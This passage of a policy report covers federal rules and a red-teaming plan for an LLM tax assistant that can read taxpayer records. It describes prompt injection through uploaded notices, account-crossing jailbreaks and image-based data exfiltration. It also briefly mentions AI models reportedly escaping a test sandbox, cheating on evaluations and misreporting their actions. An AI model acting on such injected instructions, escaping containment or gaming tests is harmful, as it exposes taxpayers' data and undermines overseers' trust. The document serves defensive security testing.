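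The contest chose finalists by score and rewarded people for breaking guardrails, so a nurse who found one dangerous omission in a summary would probably not have reached the final in Arlington. An agency that wants domain experts has to recruit them separately, as the Defense Department did.

### What the exercises left out

The published accounts of the medical pilot and of ARIA's three scenarios don't describe any attempt to reach live records. The clinicians supplied their own fictional cases, and the ARIA applications helped people with television, food and travel. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether an attacker could make an assistant open a stranger's file. Testers could check this on a system with fake records, without endangering anyone's privacy.

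The testers in the medical pilot also chose to take part, and people who volunteer to test AI may be more skilled with it, or more suspicious of it, than most of their colleagues. ARIA's group of ordinary users was very small. According to ML Strategies, NIST planned large-scale field testing when it announced the pilot in May 2024, but the published scores draw on 19 field testers. If a problem affects one user in 20, there is a 38 percent chance that all 19 testers will miss it (0.95¹⁹). The Arlington teams had only two days, while a fraudster can keep trying for months.

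There is little public evidence that the exercises led to repairs. The Defense Department hasn't said which of its 800 findings the models' developers confirmed or fixed. The same blogger wrote in *unofficial publication* (2025) that the Arlington participants' report on the weaknesses they had exploited never came out. The blogger noted the date, January 2025, and invited readers to draw their own conclusions, presumably about the change of president that month. The Decoder wrote that political pressure had reportedly kept the results from the public. The timing fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. Without the report, agencies that used similar systems couldn't check them for the 139 weaknesses.

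### Whether the programmes continue

In January 2025 the Defense Department said it was writing a playbook to help other components run crowdsourced tests. It doesn't appear to have announced a second medical round since. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, an undated policy memo, urges the department to go beyond pilots and to red-team systems before deploying them.

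ARIA continues, but mainly as a method for others to use. NIST's *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI* page lists evaluation documents only for the first pilot. In March 2026 slides, NIST (2026) described the programme as a source of resources for organizations that want to evaluate their own systems. A task group in NIST's AI consortium is to help develop a toolkit for assessing AI risks and impacts through ARIA, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*. On September 18, 2026, NIST published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations.

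Some of NIST's other recent work relies less on people. CAISI has built an automated attacker for its hijacking tests. A programme NIST launched in July 2026 runs models on datasets that the models' developers can't see, and MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* mentions no human testers.

An agency that wants people to test its chatbot as they do in ARIA will therefore probably have to find its own red-teamers, users and annotators. For the 2024 pilot, NIST expected to use about 20 staff, associates and students, none of them full-time, according to Technical.ly.

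## What federal rules require before an agency launches an assistant

Suppose the IRS plans an LLM assistant, built on an outside vendor's model, that explains notices, reads out balances and sets up payment plans for signed-in taxpayers. Before launching it, the IRS would have to follow three memoranda from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), its own AI policy, and the security rules for federal information systems. The memoranda and the IRS policy require testing, which could include attacks, but they don't require red-teaming. One memorandum lists red-teaming among the things an agency may ask a vendor about.

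The central document is OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, usually called M-25-21. OMB issued it on April 3, 2025, to replace a Biden administration memo.

### Whether the assistant counts as AI

M-25-21 covers machine learning and generative AI, but not systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". It clearly covers an assistant that writes its replies with an LLM, but it may not cover a scripted chatbot, even one that can reach the same accounts. If the IRS built a menu that fetched the taxpayer's balance, the AI rules would probably not apply, though a mistake in how the menu checked identity could expose as many balances as a jailbreak of an LLM assistant. The exclusion makes some sense, because users can't persuade a menu to break its rules, and ordinary security rules still cover it.

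In practice, it is hard to tell whether a chatbot counts as AI. TIGTA's *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated To Ensure the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024) describes an IRS refunds chatbot that processes a taxpayer's question and returns a predetermined response. Even with scripted answers, the chatbot is AI under OMB's definition if it uses a trained model to interpret the question, but not if it uses a list of keywords. In July 2023, the IRS gave TIGTA a list of 33 AI projects, and the evaluators concluded that 16 of them weren't AI.

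The Treasury Department's 2024 inventory of AI uses included an IRS collections chatbot. FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows* reported that a search for "collections" in the next year's inventory returned nothing. The article gives no reason, but the definition of an AI use may be one. A chatbot that drops off the list still needs testing. *IRS Should Analyze Chatbot Applications, TIGTA Says* (Glover, 2026) reported that in June 2026 TIGTA told the IRS to start measuring the accuracy of its collection chat services.

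### Whether it is high-impact

OMB reserves its strictest requirements for high-impact AI. A use is high-impact when the AI's output is "a principal basis" for an agency's decision or action, and that decision or action has significant or legally binding effects on someone's rights or safety. These include effects on privacy and on access to critical government services.

Setting up a payment plan probably meets the test in M-25-21, because the assistant's output commits the taxpayer to paying. Explaining a notice probably doesn't, although a taxpayer who believes a wrong explanation may overpay. The memo doesn't settle whether reading out a balance meets the test. An official could reasonably say it doesn't, because the assistant makes no decision about the taxpayer. But the model's request to open a record is also an output, and opening the wrong record harms someone's privacy.

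The high-impact label therefore depends on what the AI's output decides, and only indirectly on what the AI can read. An assistant that answers refund questions through a service account could have access to every taxpayer's record and still not get the label. Another that can open only the user's own record could get the label because it sets up payment plans. The first would be far more dangerous if someone jailbroke it. An agency can correct for this by labeling any assistant that can open personal records as high-impact, which OMB allows the agency's chief AI officer to do at any time.

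Some uses of AI are presumed to be high-impact, including detecting fraudulent use of government services. The IRS (2026) added another use in section 10.24.1 of the Internal Revenue Manual, its rulebook for staff: AI that informs or influences whether a taxpayer faces an audit. The agent in the fraud-case pilot would probably fall under at least one of these categories.

An official can reject the presumption in writing, but would have to argue that the agent's output is not a principal basis for an employee's decision. Having an employee make the final decision isn't enough on its own, because OMB says the label can apply with or without human oversight. The argument would be hard to believe if the employee read only the agent's summary.

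### What the IRS can demand from the vendor

The IRS can't attack a vendor's system thoroughly unless the vendor gives it access, so the contract matters as much as the test plan. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025) applies to contracts that agencies put out for bids on or after September 30, 2025, and to older contracts they renew after that date.

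Before choosing a vendor, an agency must test the proposed systems as far as practicable. The contract must let the agency regularly evaluate the system's performance, risks and effectiveness, and the vendor must provide the access and time needed for an independent evaluation. The agency may instead let the vendor run the tests, but it must monitor them closely and get results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable.

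A red team could rely on these terms, since attacking a system is one way to evaluate its risks. But a vendor might take "evaluation" to mean only accuracy tests and treat hostile prompts as a breach of its acceptable use policy. The IRS would avoid that dispute by stating in the contract that its testers may attack the assistant, its tools and the documents it reads.

Under M-25-22, agencies must also base any independent evaluation on data they define themselves, and they should keep that data from the vendor. Withholding it is useful for security tests because a vendor that has seen the attacks can train its model to resist those particular ones. The data should be as similar as possible to what the system will handle in use, but the IRS doesn't have to risk real tax returns. According to FedScoop, it has already deployed a synthetic data engine to test tax-processing systems and simulate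 fraud cases.

The terms on updates are weaker. OMB only encourages agencies to require that vendors meet performance standards before deploying a new version and return to the old one if the new one fails. It also says agencies should consider requiring advance notice of new features. The IRS goes further by requiring its project teams to work with vendors to include that notice in contracts. Notice alone won't show whether an attack that failed in earlier tests now works, so the IRS would also need time to repeat those tests before the change reaches taxpayers.

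M-25-22 mentions red-teaming once, in a footnote about work that the memo does not govern. According to MeriTalk, its 2024 predecessor included red-teaming and sharing the results among additional practices for generative AI. Agencies can still ask for both, but the current memo does not prompt them to.

The third memorandum, M-26-04, is specific to LLMs. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) carries out an order by President Trump that LLMs bought by the government be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must request four things from vendors:

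- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarizes such things as training, known risks and test results
- guidance for users
- a way to report outputs that break the two principles

An agency that wants more information can ask about other matters, including whether the vendor uses red-teaming to protect against bias in the model's output. Of the three memoranda, only this one connects red-teaming to a system that an agency is buying, but the request is optional and does not cover stolen records. The request is relevant to testing America.gov for even-handedness, which could be done with matched political questions. The memo lists that technique as an example of a bias evaluation.

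M-26-04 does not require system cards to include results from tests with planted instructions, though those from Anthropic and OpenAI do. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticized the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Her criticism concerns bias, but it matters at least as much for security, because vendors have an interest in publishing their best figures.

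The optional requests can still help a red team. An agency may ask for the system-level prompts, the types of output that filters restrict, and any controls a reseller has added to the developer's model. Those controls can make an assistant safer or less safe than the developer's test results suggest. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

### Which tests the rules require

The IRS must carry out the seven minimum practices in M-25-21 if it decides that its assistant is high-impact. The last column of the table is an interpretation, because the memo never uses the word "red-teaming".

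| Minimum practice | What the agency must do | Does it call for red-teaming? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | Test the system and plan how to reduce risks, reflecting expected real-world outcomes | Implied if the agency expects attacks |
| Impact assessment | Document the purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and rights, with an independent review | No, but it is a natural place to report the results |
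| Ongoing monitoring | Test and review the system after launch for harm to its performance and security | Implied |
| Training | Teach operators to interpret the output and manage its risks | No |
| Human oversight | Keep people accountable and, where practicable, build in a fail-safe | No, though an attack could test the fail-safe |
| Appeals | Offer people a timely human review of harmful decisions, where appropriate | No |
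| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate | No |

"Expected real-world outcomes" is the most useful phrase for anyone who wants a budget for red-teaming, because an agency that counts about a billion fraudulent attempts a month can hardly claim that an attack on its assistant would be unexpected. But the phrase doesn't set a minimum amount of testing. The IRS could ask the assistant 200 ordinary questions about payment plans, record the results and plausibly call that pre-deployment testing.

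If an agency can't see a vendor's code, model or data, M-25-21 requires it to test in other ways, such as querying the service and observing its outputs. This works well for catching a wrong answer about a deadline, but it would have missed the EchoLeak attack, in which the stolen text left the chat window in a request for an image. The IRS should therefore also watch the assistant's tool calls and network traffic, which it can usually do without the vendor's code.

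Another difficulty is that the memo's definition of risk may not cover leaks of taxpayer data. The memo lists "adversarial evasion or manipulation of AI" as a risk factor, such as when someone causes a system to misclassify an input. The definition covers risks that affect the outcome of a decision or action, but excludes risks to the privacy, security and confidentiality of data used as inputs to a model. When an assistant looks up a tax record, the record becomes part of the model's input. The memo therefore clearly covers a trick that makes the assistant approve a bad payment plan, but other rules may govern one that makes it reveal a stranger's income.

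A 2020 executive order that OMB and the IRS still apply provides a better argument for attack testing. The principles the IRS takes from it require AI to be resilient against "adversarial manipulation, and other malicious exploitation", and require the agency to regularly monitor and test its AI for compliance. Testing resilience against manipulation is difficult without trying to manipulate the system. The principles also cover AI that isn't high-impact, but they don't specify a method, number of attempts or passing score, so two hours of attacks by one employee might satisfy them.

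### Pilots and waivers

The IRS could skip some of the minimum practices by launching its assistant as a pilot. M-25-21 exempts pilots of limited scale and duration if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. People should be able to opt in and out when possible, and the agency should still apply the practices where feasible.

Limiting the number of users does little to limit the damage if the assistant has broad access. Suppose 1,000 taxpayers join a three-month pilot of an assistant with a service account. One of them, or a fraudster using a stolen login, could still try to open any record in the system, including those of taxpayers who never agreed to take part. A pilot of the own-record design carries much less risk. Officials who certify a pilot should ask how many records the assistant can reach as well as how many people will use it.

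Outside a pilot, the IRS needs a waiver to skip a required practice. The chief AI officer must find in writing that following the requirement would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. A missed launch date probably wouldn't qualify, though "unacceptable impediment" is open to interpretation. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, renew it every year and, where the law allows, publish a summary.

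### Who decides at the IRS

The IRS gives most of the decisions to an "accountable agency official", generally an executive or manager who is responsible for what the AI is supposed to achieve. Other bodies get involved mainly when a use is high-impact or the official wants an exception.

| Decision | Who makes it | Who else is involved |
|---|---|---|
| Is the assistant high-impact? | The accountable official | If the official rejects a presumption, the AI Assurance Team reviews the decision and the agency's data and analytics board makes the final one |
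| Has the project carried out the minimum practices? | The AI Assurance Team reviews this before the official accepts the risk | The project team carries them out |
| Can a pilot skip a practice? | The data and analytics board has the final say | The AI Assurance Team reviews the request, and the IRS's chief data and analytics officer certifies the pilot |
| Can a launched assistant skip a practice? | The Treasury's chief AI officer | The IRS advises but can't approve its own waiver |
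| Can the assistant start work? | The accountable official | The official's name and the date go into the AI inventory |

The AI Assurance Team includes people from privacy, legal and IT security offices, so it could spot a dangerous permission that a payments manager would miss. But it independently reviews the practices only for high-impact uses. If the official concludes that an assistant is neither high-impact nor on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact, the same official also accepts its risks and approves its use.

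That official also has a reason to want the launch. The arrangement follows OMB's instruction to let officials accept risk at the lowest appropriate level, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) presented avoiding new layers of approval as a benefit. A manager who runs a payment service knows it better than a distant committee, and extra approvals can delay harmless tools for months. The IRS could avoid most of that delay by sending the AI Assurance Team only the assistants that can open taxpayer records, however they are labeled.

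The policy's rules on generative AI may bar the assistant from answering taxpayers at all. Staff may not use generative AI to write to taxpayers "without appropriate validation", or to process information in ways that risk disclosing taxpayer data unless the agency has explicitly authorized and protected that use. They also may not use any output in government business without direct human review. Read literally, the last rule would prevent an assistant from replying immediately, because an employee would have to check each answer first. The IRS may mean the rule only for employees who use AI to draft their own work, but it should settle this before building the assistant.

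Testers need to read the same rules before they begin. The IRS prohibits tampering with AI systems or evading their security, except for reverse engineering that the Treasury's mission requires. It also prohibits activity that interferes with a system's integrity or performance. Penalties range up to dismissal. An employee who tried a few jailbreaks out of concern for taxpayers could therefore be disciplined, so a red team should get written permission that names the system, the dates and the kinds of attack.

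The retention rules could hamper testers too. The IRS keeps prompt logs for a year but test logs only until new ones replace them. If an attack worked in January, failed in June and worked again after an update in September, a team with only the latest logs wouldn't know that the flaw had returned.

### The separate security approval

M-25-22 requires an authorization to operate before deployment if the assistant runs as an information system for the agency, regardless of how the assistant is labeled. To grant one, a senior official formally accepts the system's security risks. Agencies needed this authorization for their databases and websites long before they used LLMs. The IRS must also complete a privacy assessment when a system involves personal information, and its AI policy requires audit trails for all access to taxpayer data. Section 6103 separately prohibits unauthorized disclosure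 of that data.

These requirements cover much of what OMB's definition of AI risk leaves out. They also apply to a scripted chatbot with account access. The audit trails would help investigators identify which records an attacker opened through a service account.

The weakness is that AI approval and system authorization are separate processes, so both could be done properly without anyone testing the assistant and its login together. M-25-21 applies to the functions that rely on AI, not to the whole information system around them. The people who approve the AI might test the assistant's answers and assume someone else has checked its login. Those who authorize the system might confirm that the login works as designed without considering that a stranger's letter could influence how the assistant uses it.

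This is most likely to happen when an agency adds an AI agent to a system it has already authorized, as the IRS may have done with its Phoenix case system. OMB advises agencies to update their authorization processes for AI as necessary, but doesn't specify what the update should include. The Federation of American Scientists found that agencies and vendors can struggle to decide when in a purchase to assess risks and impacts. A simple remedy would be a joint test in which the red team sends hostile text to the assistant and checks which records it can open with its login.

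Two government-wide programmes supply some of the detail on security. FedRAMP assesses cloud services so that agencies can reuse one security review instead of each doing its own. In August 2025, NIST proposed writing "overlays" that adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI systems, including LLM assistants and agents. Both can save the IRS work, but neither can replace a test of its own assistant, because the IRS could give an assistant on a well-secured cloud service a login that opens every tax record.

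### What the IRS has documented

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document the minimum practices for their high-impact AI. On September 28, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) published an audit of the IRS's progress. TIGTA examined five AI uses and found testing documentation for only one, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*.

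The finding concerns checks on data quality, not attempts to attack the systems, and it covers only five uses, too few to estimate a rate for the whole agency. IRS staff told the auditors that they had been doing the checks, and managers acknowledged that better documentation would probably improve decisions about risk. The auditors concluded that the managers had not made documenting the checks a priority. The missing documents still matter for security, because the official who accepts an assistant's risks may have to rely on other people's accounts of the tests, and a later red team can't tell what earlier testers tried.

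The IRS agreed with the recommendations. It said it had standardized its data checks and would complete impact assessments "as of November 2026" for the high-impact AI it had already deployed. November is about seven months after OMB's deadline. Under M-25-21, an agency must safely stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply, unless an exemption or waiver applies. FedScoop mentions neither a waiver nor a shutdown. Cohn (2026), in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, also reported that the agency had not yet assessed the risks in some cases.

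The Treasury's public inventory partly shows how often officials label AI uses high-impact. It lists 129 AI uses, 61 of them at the IRS. GAO's figures for June 2025 also imply that 61 IRS uses were open to public reporting. FedScoop identified at least 16 of the 61 as IT-related and found that only one of those was high-impact. It did not report how many of the rest were.

The tool with the label is an agent that would check the code behind the agency's cloud systems for security and compliance problems. It was still in pre-deployment. The label makes sense because a hijacked agent could hide a security flaw from the employees who rely on its reviews.

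FedScoop found one other agentic tool for the IRS in the inventory, also in pre-deployment, which would decide where to send taxpayers' scanned mail. Anyone can write to the IRS, so anyone could send this agent a letter with a planted instruction. A misrouted letter might delay a refund or keep a fraudster's reply from the staff investigating the case. The article doesn't report the tool's label, but an official could argue that routing a letter decides nothing about a taxpayer. If that argument held, the minimum practices, including pre-deployment testing, would not apply.

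## A red-team plan for an assistant that can read taxpayer records

This red-team plan is for a hypothetical assistant on a tax agency's website. The assistant tells signed-in taxpayers what they owe and can set up a payment plan. Taxpayers can also upload a notice and ask what it means. The red-team plan combines published guidance, most of it written for AI systems in general, and no agency has adopted it.

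There is no official plan to copy because guidance on testing agents is still at an early stage. In January, CAISI (2026) asked the public for case studies and best practices on securing agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent evaluation practices "are only beginning to emerge". In July, the international evaluation network NAAIMES (2026) published best practices that exclude red-teaming and agent evaluations.

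### What the assistant can reach

The team starts by listing every tool, data source and permission the assistant has. It should work from the running code, because the design documents may omit a tool that a developer added for debugging and forgot. Permissions deserve the most attention. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which CISA and its foreign partners released in May, puts privilege first among the security risks of agents.

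The invented assistant has the own-record design, so its list is short:

| Part | What it can read or change | Limit outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Balance tool | The balance for one tax year | The server takes the taxpayer's identity from the session |
| Payment-plan tool | A draft plan | The server checks the terms, and the taxpayer confirms on a separate page |
| Upload reader | The text of a PDF | The reader has no network access |
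| Guidance search | The agency's public pages | The search can't change anything |
| Chat window | The reply | The window blocks links and images that point to other websites |

The list should also cover places where records can collect unintentionally, such as stored answers, error logs and chat transcripts. It should include the software that opens uploaded files, too. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* describes an AI video service with an outdated component that could have let an attacker reach internal systems by uploading a specially made file. The flaw was outside the language model, so a team that only chatted with the service would have missed it.

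The joint guidance also recommends giving each agent its own identity, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*. The agency can then tell from its logs whether the assistant requested a payment plan or the taxpayer set it up on the website.

### Which harms and attackers count

Microsoft's red team begins with the harm and works backwards to the ways someone could cause it. Four harms matter most for this assistant:

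- someone reads another taxpayer's record
- a taxpayer's own data goes to a stranger
- the assistant changes an account without the taxpayer's consent or against the agency's rules
- a taxpayer loses money by following bad advice

A team that begins with a list of attacks can easily spend a week making the assistant swear.

The testers then describe the people who might cause each harm. Sinha and colleagues recommend writing down each attacker's goals, resources and methods, and they criticize AI red teams for ignoring easier routes to the same result. For example, a thief who has a taxpayer's password can read the balance on the ordinary website and doesn't need to jailbreak the assistant. The team will learn more by imitating a fraudster who signs in to his own account and wants someone else's balance, or one who has no account and mails fake notices.

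Some users cause harm without meaning to. A taxpayer who misreads a notice may ask for a payment plan she doesn't need, and the assistant may draft one. Microsoft thinks harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when someone has worked to get it.

Before testing starts, the agency and the testers sign rules of engagement, a document that Sinha and colleagues want AI teams to borrow from cybersecurity. It sets the scope, dates and forbidden methods. It should also name someone who can stop the test at any hour and tell testers what to do if they accidentally come across a real person's record.

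### A test copy with canary records

Testers should never attack the assistant while it is connected to real tax returns. A successful attack would show them a taxpayer's finances, which could be an unlawful disclosure.

The agency therefore builds a copy of the system and fills it with invented taxpayers. The copy needs the same model, instructions, filters and permission rules as the real system, since a difference in any of them could change the results. The invented taxpayers need complicated circumstances, and might include two people with the same name, an accountant with several clients, and a divorced couple who filed together for 2022 and separately ever since. Each former spouse may be entitled to see the 2022 balance, but neither should see the other's balance for 2025.

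Some of these taxpayers have canary records, which are fake records that the team plants to detect leaks and whose values appear nowhere else. One invented taxpayer might owe $4,817.23 and work for a company that doesn't exist. If either detail turns up in someone else's chat or in a request to an outside website, the record has leaked. The team can also put a slightly different balance in the error logs and another among the stored answers, then use the leaked balance to trace where it came from.

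A search for the exact number will miss a leak if the model writes "a bit under five thousand dollars" or translates the record into another language. The copy's server should therefore log every time a tool opens a canary record, along with the session the request came from. If the request came from the wrong session, that counts as a failure, even if the assistant's reply doesn't mention the record.

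The testers also have to cut the copy off from the agency's real systems, especially if they use AI agents as attackers. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* notes that NIST's new evaluation programme followed reports that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and compromised the Hugging Face platform. If the copy still held a forgotten login to the live tax database, an attacking agent could use it to reach real taxpayer records.

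### Testing the permissions without the model

In the first round of attacks, the testers assume that the attacker controls the model completely. They do so because, as Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* explains, a security team has to assume that an LLM given untrusted input may output anything, including any private information in that input. The simplest test is to bypass the model by signing in as one invented taxpayer and sending requests straight to the tools, as a hijacked model would.

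Testers ask for other people's records, reuse a session after signing out, propose a payment plan of one dollar a month, and try to create a plan without the confirmation page. The server should refuse every attempt. Accountants' access needs a separate test. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, includes the misuse of inherited roles in its tests for agents, according to the summary *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*. For example, an accountant who switches from one client to another should lose access to the first client's records.

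OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, from a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, recommends combining AI red-teaming with conventional application tests. The balance tool is ordinary software, so testers can attack it with ordinary methods. This is much more manageable than testing the conversation, because nobody could try every sentence a taxpayer might type. The tool accepts only a tax year, so with 200 invented accounts and 30 tax years, a script can try all 6,000 valid requests and then a long list of malformed ones.

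An engineer who didn't write the code should also read the part that takes the taxpayer's identity from the session, because a test can show that the server refused 6,000 requests but not why it refused them.

Ordinary software can still fail unpredictably. *AI Red Teaming*, a post for CISA by Spring and Bawa, gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software flaws led to several deaths in 1986. The fault was a race condition, in which operations run in the wrong order, and such faults are often hard to reproduce. A race condition in the tax assistant might give one taxpayer another's balance when both ask at once. The team can look for this by running thousands of simultaneous sessions, each with a unique balance, and checking that every balance reaches the right person.

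### Testing the model

The testers put the model back and start talking to it only after that. Its behavior still matters when the permissions work, because it can mislead the signed-in taxpayer or misuse that taxpayer's account.

| Test | Who the tester imitates | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Direct jailbreak | Any signed-in user | The model requests a tool call outside its task, or writes text that the agency has forbidden |
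| Planted instructions in an upload | A fraudster who mails fake notices | The model makes a request that the taxpayer didn't ask for, or repeats the fraudster's contact details as genuine |
| Crossing accounts | A signed-in fraudster or a former spouse | The model tries to open another person's record, whether or not the server lets it |
| Unauthorized action | A debtor who wants easier terms, or the same fraudster | The model submits a plan that breaks the rules or that the taxpayer never requested |
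| Harmful advice | A confused taxpayer | A tax specialist judges that the reply would cost the taxpayer money |

Testers should try simple attacks first. Microsoft's red team found that basic methods, which real attackers prefer, often work as well as those that need a lot of computing power. Testers can then pursue one goal, such as reading a former spouse's balance, over several sessions and by any route the rules of engagement allow. OWASP AI Exchange calls this goal-level red-teaming. It also recommends conversations in which the tester gradually reframes a request, which single prompts can't reproduce.

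Human tax specialists have to judge the assistant's advice. Microsoft found that an LLM can score simple things, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but is less reliable in specialized fields like medicine. Tax law is probably another such field. If the assistant tells a taxpayer to ignore a notice because the deadline has passed, another LLM may score the reply highly for being clear and polite, even though the advice is wrong.

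The team also needs to know which layer stopped each attack. The UK's AI Security Institute has described how a developer could test its safeguards separately, then combine the results to estimate how much effort an attacker would need. Its example concerns dangerous misuse of a model, but the method also suits a tax assistant. Suppose the input filter misses 10 percent of attacks when tested alone, and the model follows 5 percent when the filter is off. If these failures were independent, 0.5 percent of attacks would get past both layers (0.10 × 0.05). They probably aren't, because unusual wording that gets past the filter may also get past the model, so the team has to test the layers together as well.

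### Scoring from logs

An assistant's description of what it did is poor evidence. It may say it has set up a payment plan when it hasn't, or set one up without saying so. The team should score each test from the tool requests, the server's decisions, the browser's network traffic and the state of the account before and after.

Some popular testing tools don't collect this evidence. PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source red-teaming software, sends attacks to a model and scores its responses. The Cloud Security Alliance points out that PyRIT doesn't automatically verify whether an agent called a tool or changed a permission, so testers also need records from the surrounding system.

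Suppose that in 300 attempts to cross accounts, the model requests another person's record 40 times and the server refuses all 40 requests. A report that counted only stolen records would show a perfect result, even though the model made an unauthorized request in 13 percent of attempts and only the server's check prevented disclosure. The agency should report both the number of records stolen and the number of unauthorized requests. If a later update breaks the server's check, the second number shows roughly how often these attacks would succeed.

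People should also read a sample of the logs, especially those in which an automated attacker succeeded. CAISI has written about AI models that cheat on agent evaluations. An attacking agent could find a canary's balance in a configuration file the testers left accessible, and the resulting score would reflect the testers' mistake rather than a weakness in the assistant.

### What 300 failed attacks prove

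Suppose the model is stronger than in that example, and all 300 attempts to make it request a stranger's record fail. The true success rate could still be above zero. At a success rate of p, 300 independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that would produce such a clean result only 5 percent of the time:

**(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%**

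If every attempted attack in a test fails, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 3 divided by the number of attempts. If the assistant handles 5 million sessions a year and one in a thousand is an attack, it will face 5,000 attacks a year.

| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate | Successes this allows in 5,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 50 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5 |
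| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |

An agency could afford to run 30,000 automated attempts, but not to pay skilled people to make that many. A single success in 300 attempts also raises the upper bound on the success rate from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

Stricter reliability targets don't remove the problem. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents* (2026) reports that Princeton researchers, in comments to NIST, argued that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9 to 99.999 percent. Even at the top of that range, 5 million sessions would produce 50 failures. That may be tolerable if each failure is a clumsy explanation of a notice, but disclosing a stranger's tax record 50 times is much harder to accept.

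The calculation also makes the assistant look safer than the tests justify if the attempts are similar. Suppose the team wrote 10 attacks, ran each 30 times, and all 300 attempts failed. If the 10 attacks were a random sample of all those people might think of, this result would be consistent with up to 26 percent of such attacks working (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). Repeating each attack is still worthwhile because the model's output varies, but it doesn't show whether a different attack would work.

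More importantly, the bound covers only attacks like those the team tried. If all 300 were in English and none came in an uploaded file, it doesn't apply to attacks in Spanish or in uploads. Real attackers don't draw at random from the testers' list, and clever ones will look for attacks that aren't on it. Common ways of analyzing benchmarks can rely on unstated assumptions or misstate the uncertainty, according to NIST's *New Report* on statistical models for AI evaluation. Calling the assistant "99 percent secure" because 300 attacks failed would assume that real attacks resemble the tested ones, and would also misstate the uncertainty.

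So the agency can't base its pass condition for other people's records on how often attacks on the model succeed. It has to require that the server refuse requests for those records even if the model makes them every time. As long as the permission check works, the earlier exposure formula then gives zero records for any attack success rate, including the rates of attacks nobody has invented yet.

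Sampling works much better for wrongful refusals, because ordinary taxpayers aren't searching for questions that will make the assistant fail. The team can take 400 legitimate questions from call logs, remove the personal details and count how many the assistant declines. If it declines 12, the rate is 3 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 5 percent. The questions should include some that sound alarming, such as "What happens if I lied on my return?", because an assistant that treats every mention of fraud as an attack will turn away people who want to correct a mistake. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which models trained to be safe refused to explain how to buy a can of Coke.

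### Fixing, launching and testing again

Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* recommends break-fix cycles, in which a team attacks the system, repairs it and attacks again until it withstands a wide range of attacks. The agency should make repairs in the server's code where possible and rely on new instructions to the model only for the rest.

After each repair, the team reruns the attacks that worked, adds new ones and repeats the refusal test.

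The agency should write its launch conditions before the first attack, while nobody knows which of them will be inconvenient. The percentages below are illustrative, because no published standard sets them:

| Subject | Condition for launch |
|---|---|
| Other people's records | The server refuses every improper request in the permission tests, and an independent engineer approves the code. One failure blocks the launch |
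| Account changes | No plan goes through outside the rules or without the taxpayer's confirmation. One failure blocks the launch |
| Data sent outside | No canary value reaches an outside address. One failure blocks the launch |
| Harmful advice | Specialists find serious errors in few enough answers that the upper bound is below 1% |
| Wrongful refusals | Below 5% in every language the assistant offers |
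| Forbidden text that harms no one | The team records it and repairs what it can, but launches |
| Emergency shutdown | Staff have practiced switching off the payment-plan tool and the whole assistant |

Some official advice would go further and rule out the assistant. Under the joint guidance, agents should ideally handle only low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, according to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*. A tax balance is sensitive. The Australian Signals Directorate also tells organizations to consider alternatives that may carry less risk than agents, and a web page can already display a balance. The agency needs a stronger reason for the assistant than people's preference for chat. It might have one if many taxpayers can't understand their notices without seeing them explained alongside their own figures. The agency should check whether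 that is true before it pays for a red team.

If the agency goes ahead, it can follow the directorate's advice to deploy agents incrementally. For this assistant, limiting the number of abilities at first matters more than limiting the number of users. It could start by explaining notices in general terms, show balances some months later, and draft payment plans last. Human approval should remain in place for high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. The taxpayer's confirmation provides that approval for an ordinary payment plan, but an employee might also review very large ones.

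Testing continues after launch. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, urges in *AI Red Teaming* (2024) continuous red-teaming throughout the life of the AI systems that agencies adopt. *Reality Check* points out that regular rounds can reveal whether an update has reopened an old flaw. The agency should repeat the permission tests after adding a tool or changing a login, and the model and refusal tests after changing the model or its instructions. Because a vendor may change a model without saying so, the agency could also run a few dozen old attacks every night and investigate if the results change.

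### The charge of security theater

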